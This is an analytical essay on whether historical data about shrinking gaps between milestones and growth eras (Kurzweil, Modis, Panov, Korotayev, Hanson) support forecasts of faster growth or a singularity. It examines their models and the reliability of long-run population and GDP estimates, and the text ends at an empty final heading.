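# Do shrinking periods of stagnation in history support forecasts of faster growth?

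## The argument, its terms and its data

The argument from shrinking stagnation periods uses long-run history to forecast economic and technological growth. Its supporters observe that progress seems to come in bursts, such as the spread of farming from about 10,000 BCE and the Industrial Revolution of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The slow period before each burst also seems shorter than the one before. Extending this pattern into the future, some supporters conclude only that another acceleration is plausible, while others predict the year it will happen. Supporters include physicists, economists, writers of "Big History" (who treat cosmic, biological and human history as one sequence) and, more recently, people trying to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence.

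Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Progress has come in bursts, with slow periods between them.
2. The slow periods have become shorter.
3. The shortening will continue.
4. So the next burst is near or, if the present is itself a slow period, it will be brief.

Historians could in principle settle the first two premises, which are about the past. The third is about the future, so evidence for the first two can't establish it without some reason to think the pattern will hold. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sets out a version of the first two premises that he thinks nobody disputes: a phase before farming that lasted millions of years, a farming phase of about 10,000 years, and an industrial phase of about 200 years with by far the fastest growth. The industrial phase has not ended, so 200 years is only its length so far. Karnofsky also concedes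 that there are no very strong reasons to expect the timing of such phases to follow any particular pattern.

### Three meanings of "stagnation period"

Writers on the subject measure the slow periods in three different ways.

A milestone gap is the time between two consecutive entries on a list of major events in the history of life or of humanity, such as the lists used by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Alexander Panov. The list-maker put no event in the gap, but change during it need not have been measurably slow. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) turns each gap into a rate by dividing one year by the gap's length, so a gap of 1,000 years becomes 0.001 milestones a year.

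The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the human past into steady eras, periods in which the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. A steady era need not be stagnant in the everyday sense, because an economy can grow quickly at a constant rate.

A stall is a period in which growth stops speeding up, however fast it is. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts describes a stall in which growth fell well behind its long-run trend during the twentieth century and slowed over the last fifty years.

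These measures can give different results for the same century. The milestone list that Kurzweil borrowed from the physicist Theodore Modis has entries at about 1900 (radio, the car, modern physics), 1950 (the transistor, the structure of DNA) and 1995 (the internet). The gap before 1900 was 125 years, so by milestone gaps the twentieth century was the fastest yet. One of Hanson's two fits puts nearly all of that century in a single steady era, which began to dominate in 1903 and in which world product, the total output of the world economy, doubles every 15 years. Yet on one of the series in Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), world product doubled in just under 15 years between 1950 and 1970 and then took about 20 years to double again. This stall overlaps with what the economist Tyler Cowen calls the Great Stagnation in rich countries. Someone who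 uses milestone gaps to establish premise 2 and then predicts the end of a stall in growth has switched from one measure to another.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The doubling time of a quantity is the number of years it takes to double. At a growth rate of 1% a year, that is about 70 years, and at 2%, about 35. If the growth rate stays the same, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the last. Given enough time, the quantity can pass any size.

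Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached. Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 1% a year, and its growth rate rises continuously in proportion to its size, reaching 2% at size 2, 4% at size 4, and so on. Going from 1 to 2 takes 50 years, from 2 to 4 takes 25, and from 4 to 8 takes 12.5. The total never passes 100 years, however many doublings follow.

| Year | Size at a constant 1% a year | Size under hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate |
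|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 2.4 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 | 100% |

The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite in year 100, its singularity date. This date is a property of the curve, not in itself a prediction about the world. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made this point in 1960 by fitting such a curve to world population and announcing that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

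In a comment on the researcher Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020), Roodman writes the growth rate as s × y^B, where y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and the growth rate rises in proportion to size, as in the table above, if B is 1. With any B above 0, the modeled economy reaches infinite size at a definite date. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BCE, which implies that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before it.

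Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) point out in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that the number of people follows the hyperbola in population data, but in milestone data it is the rate of arrival that does, and the running count of milestones rises far more slowly. They criticise earlier writers for treating population growth and the arrival of milestones as one process. Similar singularity dates from the two kinds of data are therefore weaker confirmation of each other than they look.

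### Why shrinking gaps imply a date

The same arithmetic works for gaps between bursts. If the first gap lasts 1,000 years and each later gap is 0.3 times as long as the one before, the gaps last 1,000, 300, 90, 27, 8.1 years and so on. The infinitely many gaps after the first add up to 1,000 × 0.3/0.7, or about 429 years. In general, if the first gap has length L and the ratio r is below 1, the later gaps add up to L × r/(1 − r).

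A ratio near 0.3 does appear in the literature. *Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History* gives life about 5 billion years, human evolution about 5 million and civilisation about 5 thousand, with about six steps in each stage. Each stage is a thousandth as long as the last, so if that reduction is spread evenly over six steps, each step is about 0.32 times as long as the one before. In Korotayev's curve for the Modis list, the number of milestones per year is roughly 2 divided by the number of years left before 2029. Around 1829, with 200 years left, that is one milestone a century. After a gap of 100 years, half the time remains and the rate has doubled, so the next gap is 50 years, and each later gap is also half as long as the one before.

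The date is sensitive to the ratio between successive gaps. With a first gap of 1,000 years, a ratio of 0.5 leaves 1,000 years for everything that follows, 0.7 leaves about 2,300 and 0.9 leaves 9,000. Shrinking alone does not guarantee a date. Gaps of 1,000, 500, 333, 250 and 200 years (1,000 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) also get shorter every time, but their sum grows without limit if the sequence continues. Premise 2 as people usually state it also fits this sequence, so a dated forecast needs a stronger premise, for instance that the gaps shrink by a roughly constant proportion.

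It also requires the bursts to keep coming implausibly fast. With a ratio of 0.3, the tenth gap after the first lasts about two days. Bellina and colleagues find that their own model reaches infinity only when they treat time as continuous. If the same process moves in discrete steps, the total becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Roodman makes a related point about economies, where the time inventions take to spread prevents an infinity. A singularity date therefore shows at most that the pattern has to break before then. Growth may already be very fast when it breaks, or may have levelled off long before.

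### Where the long-run figures come from

Lists of milestones require only dates, but the versions of the argument about steady eras and stalls require figures for world output. No such statistics exist for most of the past, so researchers start from population. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and better techniques mainly increased population rather than incomes, so population is a rough guide to how much the economy could produce. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each a year, or $1.6 billion in total, in 1990 dollars.

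The population figures mostly go back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) and, for dates before 10,000 BCE, to a 1960 magazine article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. The economist Michael Kremer combined these two sources in 1993, and De Long adopted Kremer's numbers. Hanson replaced Deevey's estimates, which he considered old speculation from a single source, with newer ones based largely on genetics.

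To estimate world product from population, De Long used the years from 1820 to the Second World War, when an extra percentage point of world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He assumed the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate past incomes from past population growth. He then made a fourfold adjustment, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, for the new kinds of goods people have gained since 1800. He also published a series without that adjustment, and another that holds income constant before 1500. Income per head in 10,000 BCE is $93 in the adjusted series, $344 in the unadjusted one and $115 in the one that holds income constant.

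This method adds little information to the population figures. In De Long's preferred series, world product is flat from year 1 ($18.5 billion) to year 400 ($18.4 billion), although population rose from 170 to 190 million. This apparent stagnation arises only because slower population growth automatically lowers his estimate of income. In his constant-income series, product rises by about 12%.

The population figures are weak. De Long noted that the published estimates agree closely, but that this does not make them correct. They agree partly because their makers copied one another. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, traces how Kremer, the economic historian Angus Maddison and the Dutch HYDE database all drew on McEvedy and Jones. McEvedy and Jones had in turn relied on work from the 1940s, and they based their figure for the time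 before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of living gorillas. The problem also affects present-day charts, since Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* uses growth rates from Maddison's project for the years before 1990.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population estimates. They have Austria gaining exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800, and give Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. They assign the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to about a third of countries. The most serious problem for this question is that they defended their world total for year 1 on the ground that it fitted better on an exponentially rising curve, which makes that total poor evidence for deciding between exponential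 growth and another pattern.

Garfinkel, who calls the premodern growth data "mostly extremely unreliable", traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that an error of 1.5 times in the population for year 1 would erase the apparent speed-up after that year. In De Long's table, population goes from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time falls from about 1,850 years before year 1 to about 1,100 after it. If the true figure for year 1 was 255 million, 1.5 times the one in the table, the doubling time instead rises from about 1,700 years to about 2,000. An error of that size is well within the uncertainty that HYDE's compilers give for their own estimates, which is 75% for year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE.

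Income estimates for more recent periods are also uncertain. Felice, in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports newer work that puts European income per head in 1500 above $1,000, compared with Maddison's $771. The higher figure implies less growth in the three centuries after 1500 and more in the five before, which is enough to change when a slow period seems to begin.

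None of these sources is needed to show that income per head must have grown much more slowly than 2% a year for much of the thousand years up to 2000. Jason Crawford, in his newsletter Roots of Progress, quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer, who puts income per head in 2000 at $40,000. Had it grown at 2% a year for the previous thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. The calculation cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps, or how many jumps there were. Newberry sees two transitions in the population estimates, at the start of farming and at the Industrial Revolution, but only the second in income per head. With a single transition, there is only one completed slow period and no earlier one to compare its length with.

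## The case from milestones that come closer together

The economic record contains only one or two completed slow periods. A list of milestones can begin with the first stars, so there are many more gaps between them to compare. If those gaps shrink regularly over billions of years, through the evolution of life as well as the history of technology, the shrinking is harder to dismiss as an accident of the last few centuries.

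### Hawkins's mindsteps

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins made an early version of the argument in *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983). Mark Matthews's editorial *May Day Magic* explains that a mindstep is a point at which people collectively decide that the world is not the way they had thought. Hawkins begins with an age of chaos in 35,000 BC, when people saw the world but could not explain it. The age of myth begins in 3000 BC, order in AD 150, revolution in 1543 (the year Copernicus published his theory) and space in 1926 (the year of the first liquid-fuelled rocket). The gaps between these dates are about 32,000, 3,150, 1,393 and 383 years.

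Hawkins's equation put the next three mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051. The gaps before them are 95, 24 and 6 years, each about a quarter as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, all the later ones together would add two years, and the series would end in 2053.

The earlier gaps shrink much less evenly. The second is a tenth as long as the first, the third is 44% as long as the second, and the fourth is 27% as long as the third. A quarter is a fair average, but the mindstep after 1926 would fall in 1964 using the lowest of these ratios and in 2095 using the highest. Matthews notes that Hawkins was very cautious about the predictions, which is reasonable with only four gaps to extrapolate from.

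### The lists of Modis and Panov

Two physicists later compiled much longer lists. Modis, in Switzerland, collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and a list from the biochemist Paul Boyer. The events fell into clusters, and Modis used the peak of each cluster to date one "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet. Modis (2012) acknowledges in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that some of the material was weak, since one timeline consisted of his own guesses and another came without dates, so he supplied them.

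Kurzweil used these milestones in one of several versions of the "Countdown to Singularity" graph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He left out the big bang, which reduced the list to 27.

Panov, in Moscow, presented his own list in 2003. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life 4 billion years ago. The next two are the oxygen crisis, when oxygen from bacteria poisoned much of the existing life, and the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared. The last is the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which he pairs with the globalisation of information.

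### Korotayev's fit

Neither Modis nor Panov fitted a hyperbola to his list. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did so for both. He turned each gap into a rate (one divided by its length), which he assigned to the milestone that opens the gap, and then looked for the best curve of the form

rate = C / (t* − year)^β

Here t* is the singularity date, C sets the overall level and β sets how steeply the rate climbs as the date approaches. For any trial value of t*, this curve becomes a straight line when the rate and the years left until t* are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Korotayev could therefore try different dates and keep the one that put the points closest to a straight line.

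For the Modis–Kurzweil list the best date was 2029 and β was 1.003, so close to 1 that he simplified the formula to

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

For Panov's list, the best-fitting date was 2027, with β at 1.01 and C at 1.886. R², the share of the variation in the rates that the curve explains, was 0.9989 for the first list and 0.9991 for the second.

In the year 29, 2,000 years before the singularity date, the formula gives 2.054/2,000, or about one milestone every 974 years. For 1829 it gives one every 97 years. In Modis's list, the gaps containing those two years last 997 and 125 years. Korotayev points out that the same formula works for the age of the dinosaurs and for the age of steam. He also corrects Kurzweil's description of the trend as exponential, because an exponential curve fits these rates much worse and has no singularity date.

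The fit is less exact than you would expect from an R² of 0.999. The rates range from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, and on logarithmic scales that wide, getting a gap wrong by half hardly lowers R². For example, Modis's list has 1.65 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, but the formula gives 1.07 million. The curve describes the overall shrinking of the gaps well, but it predicts the timing of any particular milestone much less accurately.

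### How independent the two lists are

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates, and began to take them seriously only after seeing how closely the two fits agreed. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work. Panov first read Modis's article in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were in Russian, and no source appears in both bibliographies.

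The events also differ, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Neither man had tried this equation, so neither could have adjusted his list to fit it. Korotayev was even more impressed because von Foerster's equation for world population has the same form and almost the same date.

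This is the best evidence for the milestone argument, but it supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the date. Moving the singularity date from 2029 to 2045 changes the time left at the first stone tools by less than a thousandth of one per cent. It changes the time left in 1950 by a fifth. The last few entries therefore settle the date almost by themselves, and in recent history the two lists are much alike:

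| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Agriculture, about 9000 BCE | Neolithic revolution, 10,000–7000 BCE |
| Wheel, writing, early empires, about 2900 BCE | Cities, states, writing, 4000–3000 BCE |
| Greek city states, Buddha, about 440 BCE | New empires, Socrates, Buddha, 800–500 BCE |
| Fall of Rome, Muslim conquests, about 560 | Fall of Rome, spread of Christianity and Islam, 400–630 |
| Renaissance, printing, about 1460 | Printing, first industrial revolution, 1450–1550 |
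| Steam engine, political revolutions, about 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars, about 1900 | No counterpart |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, human genome, 1995 | End of the Communist bloc, global information, 1991 |

Eight of Modis's nine entries since the start of farming have a counterpart in Panov's list. In both lists the last gap begins in 1950, and it lasts 45 years in one and 41 in the other. Two people using entirely different sources could arrive at these entries if both had learned the conventional periods of world history. So it is not very surprising that the two singularity dates are only two years apart. The agreement on β is more impressive, because β also depends on the older entries, where the lists differ. Some critics go further and argue that list-making creates the whole pattern.

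The date also depends on the method. Panov assumed that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and calculated a singularity date of 2004 from his list. Korotayev's method gives a date 23 years later for nearly the same data. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had calculated 1981 from a list of his own. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams made two similar calculations, which gave 1921 and 2025. Korotayev advises against reading too much into close matches between dates from very different series.

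### Continued acceleration

People who accept the pattern disagree about what comes next. Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue. In his 2005 book, he predicts that "the Singularity" will come in 2045. He uses the term for a time when people greatly increase their intelligence by merging with the technology they have created.

In a reply that accompanies the chapter by Modis, Kurzweil accepts the objection that every technology eventually stops improving, but argues that a new technology then takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. Throughout, the number of calculations per second that a dollar could buy kept rising. Kurzweil thinks physics allows that number to grow trillions of times larger.

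However, Kurzweil limits this argument to information technology and says that GDP and population have nothing to do with his thesis. That restriction would seem to exclude most of the milestones, such as the first flowering plants and the fall of Rome. His forecast may be right, but he defends it with the history of computing, which gives little reason to extend the milestone curve.

Others do rely on the milestones, including the Big History writer Akop Nazaretyan. His *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017) extends the pattern to a crucial turning point for the whole planet near the middle of this century, and cites calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers. Korotayev objects that none of them calculated such a date. Panov's result was 2004, and neither Kurzweil nor the Australian economist Graeme Snooks had calculated a singularity date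 from his series.

### A turning point

Korotayev concludes almost the opposite from his curve. World population stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before that curve's singularity date, and he expects milestones to stop following theirs early too. He interprets a date in the late 2020s as roughly the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, which he thinks has probably already begun. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also uses the comparison with population to argue that the hyperbolic trend will not continue.

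Korotayev is right that the curve has to fail at some point, but the milestones give little evidence of whether it has failed yet. His formula predicts a gap of 63 years after 1900 and 38 years after 1950, while the gaps in Modis's list are 50 and 45 years. The first gap is shorter than predicted and the second is longer, and errors of this size are common throughout the list. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on the analogy with population and on evidence from outside the lists.

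Not everyone in this literature expects the slowdown. Widdowson (2024), in *Last Stop on the Cosmic Journey*, accepts that it is highly plausible but explores the possibility that progress keeps accelerating, with occasional setbacks, as people spread beyond Earth. He estimates that humanity would then reach complete knowledge and command of the universe in about 20,000 years, though he describes the calculation as rough and impressionistic.

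### Modis's S-curve

Modis also expects a slowdown, but he reaches that forecast by fitting a different curve. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the gap before the next milestone. He assumes all the canonical milestones are equally important. The change each one introduces is therefore proportional to one divided by the gap, which is the quantity Korotayev uses as his rate.

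Modis plots this quantity against the milestone's position in the list instead of its date. Exponential growth on this graph means that each gap is shorter than the last by the same proportion, which implies a singularity on a particular calendar date. His alternative is an S-curve, in which total change speeds up until a midpoint, then slows and levels off. In that case, the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls, and the gaps eventually get longer.

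The two curves fit the past about equally well. The S-curve fits slightly better, mainly because of the most recent point, but Modis himself calls these "weak arguments". The forecasts are very different. The table compares Modis's dates for the five milestones after the internet with the dates Korotayev's formula gives if the internet milestone falls in 1995.

| Milestone after the internet | Modis's S-curve | Modis's exponential | Korotayev's formula |
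|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 | 2012 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 | 2027 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 | 2028 |

Events since the forecast offer a rare test of the argument. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) wrote that the exponential curve predicted five new milestones by then and that he had seen none, which he took as support for the S-curve. A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet or the printing press.

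If he is right about AI, none of the curves predicted the milestone's date well. It came 14 years later than the exponential predicted, 11 years later than Korotayev's formula and 10 years earlier than the S-curve. The latest gap was 28 years, down from 45, so the milestones were still coming closer together, but more slowly than an approaching singularity would require. The result also depends on what one person, who had a forecast at stake, judged to be a milestone.

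Modis has since distilled 128 events into a new list of 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI, and fitted the S-curve to it. The new fit puts the next comparable milestone in 2050–2052, so the gap would stay at about 28 years. It also moves the peak from around 1990 to shortly before the arrival of AI.

Modis's more general reason for preferring the S-curve is that growth in nature may look exponential for a long time but always levels off. For instance, an exponential curve fits total US oil production well from 1859 to 1951, and the S-curve fits clearly better only later. This is a good reason to expect an eventual limit, but early data are a poor guide to where the limit lies. His S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off in this century, while the one he fits to the last 2,000 years levels off around the year 2700, at 1.75 trillion people.

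### Grinin's fast and slow phases

The historian Leonid Grinin's version deals most directly with stagnation. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin and colleagues divide the last 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" system that began in the 1950s. The first three lasted about 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, and Grinin's group expects the fourth to last about 135.

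Each system goes through the same six phases. In the first, basic inventions arrive in a burst. In the second, people improve and spread them, and progress slows. A further burst in the third completes the revolution. In the last three, the new methods spread, come to dominate and begin to give way to the next system. The proportions are similar each time, with the first phase taking between 28% and 33% of the whole. Each cycle is also shorter than the one before, so shrinking slow periods are built into the theory.

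On this account, the world has been in a slow second phase since the mid-1990s, and a new acceleration will begin in the 2030s, starting in medicine. The authors expect ageing populations to drive it, because older people will want better treatment and governments will want them to work for longer. They expect the effect to reverse by the end of the century, as older and more conservative societies slow innovation.

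Grinin and colleagues also fit a hyperbola to the starting dates of their phases. When they use only past phases, the singularity date is 2018. When they add the phases they expect between now and 2090, it moves to the early 22nd century. They estimated the lengths of the future phases from the proportions of earlier cycles, and they describe these lengths as highly hypothetical. The later date therefore depends on the assumption that the cycles will continue, so it is not evidence that they will. The forecast of a new acceleration in the 2030s is easier to test, since it could fail within about twenty years.

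## The case from three eras of steady growth

Robin Hanson counts only changes that raised the growth rate of the world economy, so he leaves out writing, printing and the steam engine, which all appear on the milestone lists. In an essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he argues that most inventions, however important, are part of how an economy keeps growing at its usual rate, and that only a handful of changes have raised the rate itself. That leaves far fewer cases than a milestone list does, but economists at least try to measure growth rates.

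### Adding up the eras

In the May 2000 version of his paper on the subject, Hanson fits two models to 54 estimates of world product since 2 million BC. He expresses each estimate as the number of people the output could support at subsistence.

In the first model, world product is the sum of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest dominates at first because it starts out much larger. A faster one is too small to notice for a long time, then overtakes the rest and sets the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson calls each of these eras a growth mode. The May 2000 fit has four of them, and he adds the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier reference:

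| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | more than 6.3 |

For the human eras, the last column compares world product at the end of each era with what the earlier terms alone would have produced. In the first row, it counts doublings of brain size, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable.

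The model misses the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. This comparison favors the exponentials because four terms have eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate each), while a simple hyperbola has at most three.

The evidence for steady growth in the hunting era consists of only three population estimates. Hanson uses estimates of 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC, and De Long's series gives 4 million in 10,000 BC. Population doubles about every 220,000 years in the first interval and every 250,000 in the second, which looks steady. However, the middle estimate applies to the whole period from 1 million to 500,000 BC, and Hanson placed it at the midpoint. If he had placed it at the beginning, the doubling time would have risen from about 180,000 years to 330,000. If he had placed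 it at the end, the doubling time would have fallen from about 270,000 years to 160,000. The data therefore fit steady growth, but they also fit growth that slowed down or sped up considerably.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) points out that the model also has an odd implication. Every term is present from the start, so in the model the growth that led to farming and industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago, at levels too low to measure. The hunting and farming terms each contributed about 4 million people in 4700 BC. Going back in time, the farming term halves every 860 years, so it falls below one person around 24,000 BC. The model therefore can't describe how farming began, although it can be used to date when farming took over.

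### Letting one era blend into the next

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the era with a 58-year doubling time. It seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows. His second model therefore drops it and gives each transition an adjustable speed. If x is the size of the old term and y the size of the new one, world product is

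C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. To include a third era, Hanson uses the result for the first two as x in the same formula, with a different value of a.

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new term, y. Suppose y is a tenth as large as x. With a = 1, C is the ordinary sum of x and y, and y has a weight of 9%. With a = 2.4, its weight is only 0.4%, so the economy grows at almost the old rate until shortly before y overtakes x, and then switches quickly. With a = 0.094, the weight is already 45%, and the transition is very slow.

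Those last two values are the ones Hanson estimated for farming and industry:

| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the era before | Doublings | a for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
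| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

This version also has eight adjustable numbers and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson prefers it, and interprets a high value of *a* as a sign that the new way of living replaced the old one. That makes sense for farming, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. He interprets a low value as a sign that the two helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

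The dates for industry are harder to accept. In this fit, the industrial era does not begin to dominate until 2020, and its true doubling time is 6.3 years. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast. Hanson argues that the transition is still going on, so the doubling time of about 15 years that he saw in 2000 was a mixture of old and new growth. He concludes that much of today's economy outside farming must belong to the "old" era.

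But the formula doesn't divide the economy into an old part and a new part. When x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times as large as either. For a = 1 that is twice as large, as you would expect. For a = 0.094 it is about 1,600 times as large, so in 2020 the old and new terms would together make up roughly a thousandth of world product. The rest comes from the way the formula combines them. The model describes the shape of the growth curve well, but there is no good reason to think the present economy contains one that doubles every 6.3 years.

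Hanson looks for what drives the industrial era among things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the Industrial Revolution. He finds that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, though world product at that time took around a century to double. The number of engineers in the United States doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He takes this as weak evidence that the industrial era is driven by specialists sharing knowledge.

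### Shorter in years but not in doublings

An era's length is its doubling time multiplied by its number of doublings. In the blended model, the hunting era lasted 8.9 doublings of 224,000 years each, or about 2 million years. The farming era lasted 7.6 doublings of 909 years each, or about 6,900 years. It was about 290 times shorter, mostly because growth was about 250 times faster.

Once growth had sped up that much, it was almost inevitable that the eras would get shorter. For the farming era to last as long as the hunting era, the economy would have had to double about 2,200 times, which would multiply it by a number more than 600 digits long. Someone who cites both faster growth and shorter eras is therefore mostly using the same evidence twice.

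The forecast also depends on a separate fact, that the eras had similar numbers of doublings. If farming had lasted 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, it would have continued until about the year 9700 and still been far shorter than the hunting era. In a 2004 essay, Hanson argues that if each era is much faster than the last and doubles about as many times, the transitions must come closer together, which would explain why major events seem to cluster near the present.

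The similarity between the numbers depends on which eras you include. The two completed human eras in the blended model have similar numbers of doublings, 8.9 and 7.6. Animal brains had about twice as many, and the unnamed era in the first model had fewer than half as many. The 2004 essay also treats the expansion of the universe as a still earlier era, which has barely completed one doubling.

Hanson suggests the pattern may arise because a new way of growing is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may produce more attempts to discover one. Both theories explain why an era would end when the economy reaches some size instead of after a fixed number of years, but not why that size should be a few hundred times larger each time, as a constant number of doublings implies.

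### The forecast

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that the number of times world product doubles before a transition and the factor by which growth then speeds up each follow their own distribution, which stays the same at every transition. Each past value is then a sample of what might happen next. For example, the economy grew about 250 times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era. If growth speeds up by that factor in the next era, an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years will fall to 1.3 weeks.

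The May 2000 version gives these results:

| Forecast | Sum of four terms | Blended model |
|---|---|---|
| Next doubling time | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Transition date, from earlier human eras | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Transition date, from animal brains | 2162 | 2072 |

For the blended model, Hanson also counts doublings of the industrial term itself, starting in 2020, when it begins to dominate. On this count, the earlier human eras put the transition in 2067 and 2075, and animal brains put it in 2120. The choice of what to count therefore moves the date by decades and determines whether the transition is still to come or should already have happened.

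Only one of the three speed-ups behind the blended model's estimates of the next doubling time is a completed change in the growth of world product, so he is too generous in calling their agreement "remarkably precise". The first compares animal brains with the human economy. The third ends at the estimated 6.3-year doubling time, but that transition is only half finished on the model's own terms. With the 15-year doubling time that economists had observed, industry is about 60 times faster than farming instead of 140.

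Hanson's later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, does use this range of 60 to 250, and concludes that an economy now doubling every 15 years or so would soon take between a week and a month to double. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. To get about a week, you have to start from the six-year doubling time.

Hanson's forecast also became more extreme between versions, and his wording became more cautious. He announced the first forecast in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), with a next doubling time of one month to four years, which nearly matches the range from the sum of four terms. The revision he announced in April 2000 contains the blended model and gives the doubling time in weeks. The May text says that the world will "likely" see the change within the next century. In a later version, which Karnofsky quotes on Cold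 Takes, Hanson writes only that the world "could" see it, with a doubling time of two weeks or less. The abstract of the final version states that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

### Is the next era overdue?

The early dates have passed without a transition, which Hanson takes to mean that one is overdue. The IEEE Spectrum article counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. Using the 16 doublings of animal brains instead, it gives a date of about 2075. *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, also concludes that a transition is overdue and expects one within a century or so.

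Another explanation for a missed date is that eras do not share a typical number of doublings. The count for industry also depends on which data series is used. Hanson used the one that includes De Long's fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods, which adds two doublings. Without the adjustment, industry's count by 2000 falls from 9.2 doublings to about 7.2, which is fewer than either hunting or farming had. An exact figure would require fitting the model again, but on this count the next era was not overdue when Hanson wrote the paper.

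### What the transition would look like

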